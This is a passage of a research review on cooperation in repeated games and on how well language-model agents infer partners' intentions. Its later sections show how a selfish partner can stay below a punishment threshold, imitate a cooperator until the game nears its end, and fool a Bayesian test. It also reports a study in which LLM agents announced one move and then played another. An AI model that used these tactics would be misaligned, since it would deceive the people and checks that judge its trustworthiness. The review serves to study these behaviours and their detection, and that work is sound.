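Suppose recognising intentions lowers a player's score by *k* points a round. In a population where everyone already cooperates, a player that cooperates without recognising intentions scores *k* more, so the ability tends to disappear once cooperation is established. The 2012 strategy can prevent this if it detects unconditional cooperators and exploits them. Tit-for-tat is harder to keep out, because it also cooperates with cooperators and avoids losing *k*, but can't be exploited in the same way. To keep it out, the recogniser must gain more than *k* a round from handling accidents better. If accidents are rare, even a small *k* could outweigh that gain.

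Reasoning more deeply about an opponent may not improve a player's results, even when the extra reasoning carries no penalty. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players at five levels of sophistication. A level-0 player learns how often its opponent makes each choice, a level-1 player models how a level-0 player learns, and so on up to level 4. Every pairing played 512 rounds of hide and seek, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and of battle of the sexes, in which both gain by coordinating.

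In hide and seek, players beat those at lower levels, and evolution eventually left only level-4 players. In battle of the sexes, going beyond level 2 gave no advantage. Two level-0 or two level-1 players failed to coordinate, but a level-1 player did best of all when its partner was more sophisticated, apparently because the partner adapted to it.

Neither game is a social dilemma; in battle of the sexes, nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. Still, the results suggest that competition creates the pressure to read minds ever more deeply. A conditional cooperator would face some of that pressure from cheats, but less from partners who want to cooperate and only need to understand it.

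### Knowing who the partner is

*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, May 2026) suggests that cooperation can evolve with much less than the ability to recognise intentions. Many earlier models gave each player one probability of cooperating with everybody. Morozov and Feigel let players' willingness to cooperate vary with the opponent, for example with its appearance or patterns of behaviour. With this change alone, their simulated populations reached high levels of cooperation without kinship, spatial structure or explicit reciprocity.

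In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov says that two players who cooperate get 10 points each, two who defect get 0, and one who cheats a cooperator gets 20 while the victim loses 10. Under the usual assumption, payoffs in a simulated population fall to zero in about 500 generations. In the new model, players recognise which group an opponent belongs to, and may cooperate with their own group and a second while cheating a third.

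The payoffs help to explain why defectors don't always win. Suppose everyone in group A cooperates with other members, so each earns 10 points a game, and a newcomer from group B defects against them. If A's members already defect against B, the newcomer earns 0 and its group doesn't spread. If they cooperate with B, the newcomer earns 20 and its group spreads. As B grows, its members meet one another more often. If they cooperate among themselves, the population settles at 10 points again, and if they don't, it falls to 0. A group that takes over and lasts is therefore likely to have members who cooperate with each other.

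The cooperation isn't permanent. Morozov describes long stable periods in which one group dominates, interrupted by chaotic periods when a new mutant begins to outcompete it. Steigman (2026), in *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, calls cooperative populations remarkably resilient, but the accompanying figure shows one simulated population becoming almost fully cooperative and another collapsing into selfishness.

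The study undercuts the idea that cooperation needs players who can work out each other's motives. Players must still consistently identify the same opponent over many encounters. That is a strong requirement in nature, where recognition often relies on several cues and is rarely exact (*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, 2026).

Partner-specific responses are also less precise than conditional cooperation. A player in this model can cheat a group that has never harmed it, just because its ancestors did well by doing so. Selection needs many generations to separate useful responses from harmful ones, whereas a conditional cooperator may have only one game to judge a stranger.

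## How well do language models infer a partner's intentions in repeated games?

A language model can play a repeated game if its prompt describes the rules and lists the earlier rounds. Understanding the partner can then mean describing what the partner is doing (for instance, copying the model's last move), correctly predicting the partner's next move, or choosing a move that suits the partner's behaviour.

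People who can predict others' behaviour can usually adapt to it too. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers can't assume the same of language models. They call predicting others' behaviour *literal theory of mind* and adapting to it *functional theory of mind*, and point out that most tests measure only the first.

Even a correct prediction doesn't settle what the partner intends, since an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave alike until the agent defects.

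### Predicting a move without acting on it

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested prediction and action separately in GPT-4:

1. The prompt gives the payoffs of a two-player game, with the neutral labels F and J for the options.
2. GPT-4 chooses an option, and a program adds both players' moves and scores to the next prompt. A game lasts ten rounds.
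3. In a second version, the prompt asks GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move.
4. In a third version, GPT-4 makes this prediction first and then chooses its own move.

In the battle of the sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so their choices differed about every other round. Yet it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, and from round 3 if the prompt described the game as between two other players. When it had to predict its partner's choice before making its own, it alternated from round 6.

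In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who defected once and then always cooperated. It may still have recognised that the partner was cooperative. When the prompt told GPT-4 exactly what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which earns the most against someone who never retaliates. GPT-4 cooperated again from round 3 when the prompt said instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

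Riemer and colleagues had open models play longer games of 100 rounds. In rock, paper, scissors, a win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the partner made the same move every time. The researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model to predict the partner's move. They measured how many points per round the model fell short of the best possible play, and compared this with the shortfall if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

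| Model | Game and partner | Moves predicted correctly | Points lost per round | Loss if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | Rock, paper, scissors, fixed move | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Rock, paper, scissors, fixed move | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Prisoner's dilemma, fixed move | 97.8% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Rock, paper, scissors, fixed move | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
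| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Prisoner's dilemma, fixed move | 83.1% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 88.9% | 4.79 | 0.95 |

In rock, paper, scissors, Llama-2 70B predicted nearly every move its partner made but still played about as badly as choosing at random, which loses 1 point a round. The DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, played very well against a partner with a fixed move, although its predictions were often wrong.

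The prisoner's dilemma results need more careful interpretation, because defection earns the most against any partner whose move never changes. A model that repaid a steady cooperator with cooperation would therefore count as failing, although a conditional cooperator should do just that. A tit-for-tat partner is a fairer test, because the best reply is to cooperate until near the end. The DeepSeek model lost 4.79 points a round against tit-for-tat, while a simple learning program that tracked only the last round's moves lost 0.25. The DeepSeek model had probably settled on defection, which works against a fixed partner but not against one that retaliates.

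### Partners who respond

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models treat generous and extortionate partners differently. Both kinds of partner cooperated with probabilities that depended on the previous round. The generous ones kept mutual cooperation going, while the extortionate ones exploited it. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four such partners. Its score was its rate of cooperation with the generous partners minus its rate with the extortionate ones.

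The three reasoning models averaged +0.29, with scores of +0.53 for Qwen3-8B, +0.33 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and +0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Two models trained to follow instructions, without a long reasoning stage, averaged −0.03. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

A model can get a high score without judging its partner's type. Tit-for-tat would get a positive score just by copying its partner's moves, because extortionate partners defect more often. A low score is more informative because it means the partner's behaviour made little difference to the model's.

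The same models did better when the prompt summarised the partner. In one-round games with strangers, the prompt gave each stranger's public reputation score and a short history. The instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones, and the reasoning models 53 points more often. So the instruction-tuned models could use a reputation, even though they hardly distinguished between partners they had to judge from play.

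Qwen3-8B's written reasoning contains another kind of error. In one game it estimated from the history that its partner cooperated half the time. With the usual payoffs, defecting against such a partner earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points in the next round and cooperating earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so its reasoning favoured defecting. The estimate may have been accurate, but the calculation assumes that the model's choice won't affect how the partner plays later.

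Suppose instead that the partner cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 30% of the time after it defects. An agent that always cooperates then averages 2.7 points a round, and one that always defects averages 2.2. To work out that cooperating scores higher, the model has to estimate how the partner responds to each move, because the partner's overall rate of cooperation doesn't show this.

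When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best payoff in one round may not lead to the highest total, its score rose from +0.53 to +0.80, mostly because it now kept cooperating with generous partners. Evidently it could already tell the partners apart better than its earlier play suggested. The reminder didn't help an instruction-tuned model.

### Hypotheses in words

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that has to write down what it thinks of each other player and test it. A language model does the thinking, and ordinary software handles memory and movement:

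1. The agent stores what it has seen, done and earned.
2. The language model reads this record and writes a hypothesis about another player's strategy, such as "always defects". It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, so that it can refine them.
3. It predicts the player's next behaviour separately under the new hypothesis and up to five old ones.
4. Each hypothesis earns a reward *r* of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Its value V then changes by 0.3 × (*r* − V).
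5. Once a value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. If several pass, it uses the best one, and if none does, it uses the newest.
6. The language model turns the plan into smaller goals, such as walking to a certain square, and a pathfinding program carries them out.

If values start at zero, a hypothesis needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold of 0.7. A single wrong prediction always drops it back below the threshold, since even the maximum value of 1 falls to 0.4. This lets the agent react quickly when a partner changes strategy, but it would also make the agent abandon a correct hypothesis after an accident. An agent using Bayes' rule would be less likely to do so, because it can take the accident rate into account.

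The scores also can't separate hypotheses that make the same predictions. For example, "always cooperates" and "cooperates as long as I do" predict the same moves until the agent defects.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four environments from Melting Pot, a collection of games in which players move around a map and see only part of it. The four were a cooperative cooking game, two versions of a game like rock, paper, scissors, and a prisoner's dilemma. Across 30 scenarios with unfamiliar partners, the agent beat other language-model agents in most scenarios of every environment. It did better than players trained by reinforcement learning in three of the four environments, even though some of those players had trained for about a billion steps. Removing parts of the system showed that scoring and refining the hypotheses mattered for its success.

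These games are closer to Coins than a payoff table is, because the players have to act over space and time. But the agent often tested its hypotheses against the items a player had collected by the time the players met. Those items largely determine whether a player cooperates or defects, so the agent didn't have to recognise cooperation from a path alone.

### What a longer history does

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that giving models more evidence about a partner often made cooperation less likely, even though such evidence should help them judge the partner. They tested seven open models on the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players do well if both make high claims but each gains by undercutting the other. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds. The prompt contained between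 0 and 80 earlier rounds, a statement that another round would very probably follow, and an instruction to aim for a high total.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time when they could see one earlier round. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives cooperation rates for some of these combinations.

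| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 89% | 35% | 8% |

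Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the prompt had caused the drop in cooperation in the trust game. They kept 80 rounds visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the drop was due to the content of the history, not its length.

The models may have judged their partners correctly, since a record full of defections is evidence against a partner and a conditional cooperator should respond to it. But each player's retaliation becomes part of the record the other reads, much as two approximate Markov tit-for-tat players can count each other's punishments as theft.

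Another experiment paired a player that could see 2 rounds of history with one that could see 80. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout player with the short history cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. Both players were copies of the same model, so the longer record seems to have made the second player less likely to cooperate again after a defection. An agent that read the whole record but gave old defections less weight might avoid this.

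### Labels for the models' own play

Other studies classify the strategy that the language model itself is playing. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize four strategies in simulated games: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The best classifier, a recurrent neural network, identified the right strategy about 94% of the time when 5% of moves were errors. The researchers then applied it to ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models and kept only the labels it assigned a probability above 0.9.

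Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's play most often resembled unconditional cooperation (31.7%), and Mistral Large's resembled tit-for-tat (29.9%).

Those labels may overstate how much reciprocity there was, because a classifier with four options can be very confident about play that fits none of them. In a follow-up by much of the same team, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) checked the labels against the strategies' exact rules. They collected 10,000 games from five newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20) and found that 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels went to play that didn't exactly follow any of the four rules.

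The follow-up also measured how much a model's next move depended on its own last move and on its partner's. For tit-for-tat, only the partner's last move matters. In all five models, the model's own last move predicted its next move better than the partner's did, and Qwen3 cooperated less after its partner had cooperated. But each player's prompt called it either cooperative or selfish. A player that always defects because its prompt calls it selfish will look as if it is following its own last move, so the comparison may understate how much the models attended to their partners.

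More surprisingly, Grok 4.20's rate of cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% across ten payoff scales, even though multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game the same. We can't treat this variation as a judgement about the partner.

### Correct answers, unchanged play

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool doesn't reach 120 units by the end, the players may all lose what they have kept. Contributing 2 units every round is an equal share of the target.

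In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models whether it paid more on average to reach the target by contributing equal shares or to contribute nothing and miss it. The right answer changes when the risk passes 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A strongly risk-averse player could reasonably play this way. The questions were also about the stakes rather than the partners.

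In other games, one model played with five scripted partners, who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4 or copied the group's average. The models played the most profitable strategy in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 that strategy was to pay the equal share. But the prompt hadn't told them to maximise their own payoff, and an agent may contribute early on to find out what its partners are like.

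Contributing after the outcome is settled is harder to justify. If the partners never contribute, the target is usually out of reach after six rounds. Qwen3-235B still contributed an average of 12.1 units out of a possible 16 or so after that point. Grok 4.20 contributed 11.1, and the other three models contributed almost nothing. Some of this waste may be due to poor arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the pool's running total.

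Despite the study's title, the models did respond to their partners. In games where partners contributed fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. When its partners always contributed 4, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 4.5 units in the whole game, which was close to the best response.

These models are much newer than GPT-4 or Llama-2, but they aren't the strongest available. Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might run in large numbers. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite are their makers' cheaper lines, and the Qwen and Grok versions answer without a separate reasoning stage. The results may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026.

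### Inference learned through play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models from scratch, without human text, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. It had to work out which kind of partner it had from the moves alone.

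The agents learned to cooperate with one another under two different training algorithms. They ended up defecting against each other when the researchers revealed the partner's identity or strategy at the start, or when the agents trained only with another learner. Agents that were told about their partner, or always trained with the same kind, had no reason to learn to infer a partner's behaviour during the game.

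Weis and colleagues studied step by step how agents come to cooperate. They first trained an agent against varied fixed strategies, and it learned to work out its partner's strategy and switch to the best response within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort its adaptable partner by getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained together, their attempts to extort each other made both more cooperative, until they mostly cooperated.

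One of the training algorithms rewarded only the agents' moves, so inferring the partner's strategy helped only if it led to better play. A language model learns mainly to continue text, and that training doesn't tie its predictions about a partner to its choice of moves. This may be why Llama-2's predictions and moves so easily failed to match. But the experiment with frozen agents also shows that adapting well can be dangerous, since a partner can exploit an agent that always gives the best response to what it has just inferred.

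### Does the stated judgement drive the move?

The reason a model gives for its move may have had little effect on the choice, even without any attempt to deceive. Experiments that change what the model reads or writes provide better evidence of what influenced the move than its explanation does.

GPT-4 played better when it predicted first, which suggests that a written prediction can influence the next move. Riemer and colleagues found a similar but partial effect in Mixtral. When Mixtral answered the prisoner's dilemma as an ordinary question, it lost 2.37 points a round. Its own predictions were right 97% of the time, and adding them to the prompt reduced the loss to 1.10. If Mixtral had followed them faithfully, the loss would have fallen to 0.11.

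Llama-3 70B was also told what its partner's next move would be. In rock, paper, scissors, this reduced its loss from 0.44 to 0.24 points a round. A player who knows the partner's next move can always avoid losing, so at least part of the model's failure was in choosing a reply, not in predicting the partner's move.

When Liu and colleagues removed the written reasoning, longer histories generally did less damage. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. These figures come from the game in which the model struggled most, so they are an extreme case, but the reasoning clearly affected the moves. However, what the model wrote about its partner was not decisive, since in other games it often mentioned past defections and cooperated anyway.

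The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They had chosen the examples for their reasoning rather than their moves, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does. The model played against copies of itself, and only a partner who kept defecting could have shown whether its cooperation was unconditional.

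A more direct test would keep the history fixed and change only the sentence that states the judgement, for example from "Red is punishing me" to "Red is selfish". If the judgement affects Blue's move, Blue should make amends with the first sentence and stop cooperating with the second. Cross and colleagues' agent would suit this test well because it passes its chosen hypothesis to the planning stage as text that a researcher could edit.

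## Can a partner fool the test?

A selfish partner that knows the agent is judging it can plan its moves around the test. It only has to cooperate enough to pass, and how much is enough depends on what the agent measures.

### Staying below the threshold

In the earlier Coins examples, each theft added about 1.1 to Red's balance, and Blue's threshold T was 2, so Red can steal one coin without punishment if it behaves perfectly for the rest of the game. Red's unpunished gain can't exceed T, however long the game lasts.

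Lerer and Peysakhovich's proof that a self-interested partner does best by cooperating doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the exact strategy, in which any positive debit starts a punishment.

Blue's estimation errors make an early theft riskier for Red, who can't see the balance. If each debit has a random error of 0.07, stealing a coin on the first step raises Red's chance of a punishment during a 500-step game from about 20% to about 57%. A punishment takes about 4 points from Red, so the added risk loses Red about 1.5 points on average, more than the 1.1 gained from the theft. Red does better to wait until near the end. Blue needs 17 steps of grabbing coins to cancel the 2.2 points gained from two thefts, so when fewer than 17 steps remain, even a second theft leaves Red ahead, however long a punishment Blue intends. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games that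 ended at random, which leaves no safe moment to steal. Their tournament games had a fixed length, but none of the strategies counted the steps.

Blue might let old debits fade so that errors don't keep adding up. Suppose it multiplies the balance by a number *f* before adding each new debit:

Wₜ = *f* Wₜ₋₁ + Dₜ

Red's thefts then fade from the balance too, so after each one Red can wait until the balance has dropped to 0.9 and steal again. T is still 2 in the table. The last column assumes that the estimates are exact and that Red can reach a blue coin whenever it wants one.

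| *f* | Typical random error in the balance after 500 steps | Coins Red can steal in 500 steps without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 32 |

In the last row, Red takes nearly half of the roughly 68 blue coins that Blue would collect in a cooperative game. But the errors are now small enough that Blue can lower the threshold. With *f* at 0.95 and T at 0.9, a single theft triggers a punishment about four times in five, while an honest partner has less than a 2% chance of being punished at any point in the game.

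This works in Coins because a theft can't be smaller than one coin. If Red could gain a small amount *g* at every step, its balance would level off at *g*/(1 − *f*). Red would then be safe as long as *g* stayed below T(1 − *f*). With the lower threshold, that limit is 0.045 points a step, or 22.5 points over the game. Without fading, Red could take at most 2 points.

### Acting as a cooperator until the end is near

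If the agent tries to infer the partner's type, a selfish partner can hide by acting like a cooperator. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how long this is worthwhile. On their scale, mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, so with the usual payoffs a lone defector gets 2 and its victim −0.5.

If both players know that both are selfish, and know how many rounds there are, they never cooperate. Both defect in the last round because there is no later round in which the other could retaliate. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

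Now suppose Blue thinks there is a small probability δ that Red can only play tit-for-tat. Red is in fact selfish, and *n* rounds remain:

1. If Red defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, it reveals that it is selfish. It gets at most 2 in that round and nothing afterwards, because both players then defect until the end.
2. Blue can expect at least δ*n* − 0.5 if it cooperates until Red defects and then defects itself. Blue therefore has a good reason to cooperate when *n* is large.
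3. If Red copies Blue's moves, its total stays within 2.5 of Blue's, so Red also earns a lot when *n* is large.
4. Comparing these payoffs shows that Red plays tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain.

If δ is 10%, that means more than 62 rounds. In a 1,000-round game, a selfish Red would therefore imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 938 rounds. Even if δ were only 1%, it would do so for at least the first 398. Red may well continue for longer, because the bound is loose. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, Blue is certain that Red plays tit-for-tat, so it should defect only in the last round, but their formula allows for defection in the last ten.

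While one kind of Red imitates the other, Blue "infers nothing" from Red's moves. Both kinds make the same move with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves δ unchanged, and 900 rounds of cooperation are no better evidence than one. Red's moves become informative only near the end, when few rounds are left in which to protect cooperation.

An agent that assumes selfish players don't plan ahead will overestimate how much a partner's gift reveals. In the give-or-keep game, a single gift from Red lowered the Bayesian Reciprocator's belief that Red was selfish from 25% to 1%. But a selfish Red who was planning ahead would have given too, so an agent that allowed for this would have stayed at 25%.

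Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory on people and found that it predicted their play well. The theory doesn't explain why Blue should suspect that Red plays tit-for-tat. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, offers an evolutionary model that includes both rational and tit-for-tat players, so the suspicion is reasonable. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that players can cooperate in equilibrium if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge.

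### Faking the Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim that nobody can fake their agent's behaviour without adopting it. They contrast this behaviour with a badge or other visible mark of a cooperator, which a cheat could copy. A cheat that looked like a cooperator would soon reveal itself by defecting.

The claim holds for complete imitation, because a partner who makes the same choices as a cooperator in every situation has adopted the behaviour, whatever its motive. It also holds if selfish partners care only about the current round, because they never give on purpose. But a partner who plans ahead can fake the behaviour for part of the game, and that may be enough to fool the test.

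Suppose Blue is a Bayesian Reciprocator and plays give-or-keep with Red. Each player takes nine turns, and Blue goes first. The scores below use the same starting beliefs and 2.5% error rate as before, and assume no accidents happen.

| Red's behaviour | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | 18 | 18 |
| Selfish, never gives | 3 | −1 |
| Gives four times, then keeps five times | 23 | 3 |

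In the last row, Blue gives on all nine turns. Each time Red keeps, this cancels one of its earlier gifts in Blue's calculation, much as blunders reduce the debit. Before Blue's last turn, Red has given four times and kept four times, so Blue's belief that Red is a reciprocator is back at 50%, above the one-third Blue needs in order to give. Red then keeps once more, when Blue can no longer respond.

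Blue could protect itself by allowing for the possibility that Red changes type. If it assumed a 5% chance at every turn that Red had turned selfish, its trust would fall to about 21% the first time Red kept, and it would stop giving. But it would also stop giving even if Red had kept only once, by accident.

The published simulations included no partner that counted the remaining rounds. A proper test of the claim would add a selfish player that knows the length of the game and imitates a reciprocator until cheating would score higher. It should also compare fixed lengths with random ones. With a random length, Red could no longer plan to cheat on the last turn, when Blue cannot retaliate, but it could still exploit Blue by alternating between giving and keeping.

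In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to limits on which strategies could take part. In his own simulations, which kept the incentives of a game with a known end, defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, though partial cooperation sometimes lasted a long time first.

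### Planning further ahead than the agent

*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) simulated this kind of deception in a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return.

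The players differ in *guilt*, which is how much they dislike earning more than their partner. A player's utility is its own payoff minus its guilt times any lead it has over its partner. If the investor sends all 20 units, the trustee has 60. Returning half is worth 30 to any trustee. Keeping everything is worth 60 to a trustee with no guilt, 36 to one with a guilt of 0.4, and nothing to one with a guilt of 1. The trustee with a guilt of 0.4 therefore shares only if doing so will bring larger investments later.

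Each player starts by assuming its partner is equally likely to have any of the three levels of guilt, and updates this belief after every move. Players look 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead. Some investors only try to infer the trustee's guilt, while more sophisticated ones also consider how the trustee might be trying to influence them. Hula and colleagues simulated 60 games for each pairing.

A trustee with a guilt of 0.4 that looked seven rounds ahead began by returning more than a fair share, then exploited the trust it had built. Simple investors believed almost to the end that this trustee had a guilt of 1. Sophisticated investors who also looked seven rounds ahead were never sure of its guilt, and cut their investments soon after the returns fell. But the trustee easily exploited sophisticated investors who looked only two rounds ahead, and did so for nearly the whole game.

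The last group may have done so badly because every player in the model assumes that its partner plans as far ahead as it does. An investor who looks two rounds ahead therefore can't anticipate a seven-round deception. The Bayesian Reciprocator makes a more extreme version of this mistake, because it assumes that selfish players don't look ahead at all. The trustee needs foresight too. When both players looked two rounds ahead, the trustee started exploiting the investor too early and built up much less trust.

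### Language models that say one thing and do another

A partner can also try to mislead the agent with words. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its move publicly and then chose its actual move. Afterwards, it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of 126 conditions.

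How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups of identical models, the rate ranged from 0% to 62% for Claude, 15% to 97% for GPT and 10% to 99% for Llama. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches matched the agent's earlier written plan. This doesn't prove that the plan caused the breach. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The final prompt also showed the agent its plan.

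A player who breaks an announcement hasn't necessarily defected. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but if only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each.

| Model, playing with copies of itself | Announcements broken | Usual behaviour | Average score |
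|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Announced cheap, ordered expensive | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Announced expensive, ordered cheap | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Announced expensive, ordered expensive | 2.00 |

Llama was the only model that cooperated in this game, but it also broke the most announcements, so a test that treated every broken announcement as defection would rate it the least cooperative. The agents' own trust ratings were misleading in a similar way. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, average trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 as they began to announce their orders truthfully, even though they kept ordering the expensive dish.

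Llama seemed to believe other models' announcements, and this lowered its score. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points among four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. But when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 points more than the GPT agents did.

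The prompts didn't include the number of rounds, so the experiment can't show whether a model given that number would cooperate until near the end and then cheat.

### If the imitation lasts

If fear of punishment keeps Red from stealing, Blue collects as many coins as it would with a partner that cared about Blue. If Blue is interested only in Red's conduct, it loses nothing and may even prefer not to expose Red's pretence. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Blue knows that Red is selfish, but Red isn't sure that Blue knows. Red keeps playing tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Blue, and Blue pretends to be fooled because it profits too.

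Such an agent still needs to know when the imitation would stop. Under Kreps and colleagues' bound, with δ at 10%, players defect only in the last 63 rounds, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both. Those rounds make up 6.3% of a 1,000-round game and 0.6% of a 10,000-round one, so late cheating matters less in longer games.

This calculation assumes that the stakes are the same in every round. Suppose instead that 20 rounds remain, continued cooperation is worth 2 points a round to Red, and Red gets one chance to gain 50 points by cheating. Cooperating for all 20 rounds would earn Red only 40 points, so an imitator would cheat, but a partner who cared enough about Blue would not. If Red has never faced such a temptation before, Blue can't tell from Red's record which kind of partner Red is.
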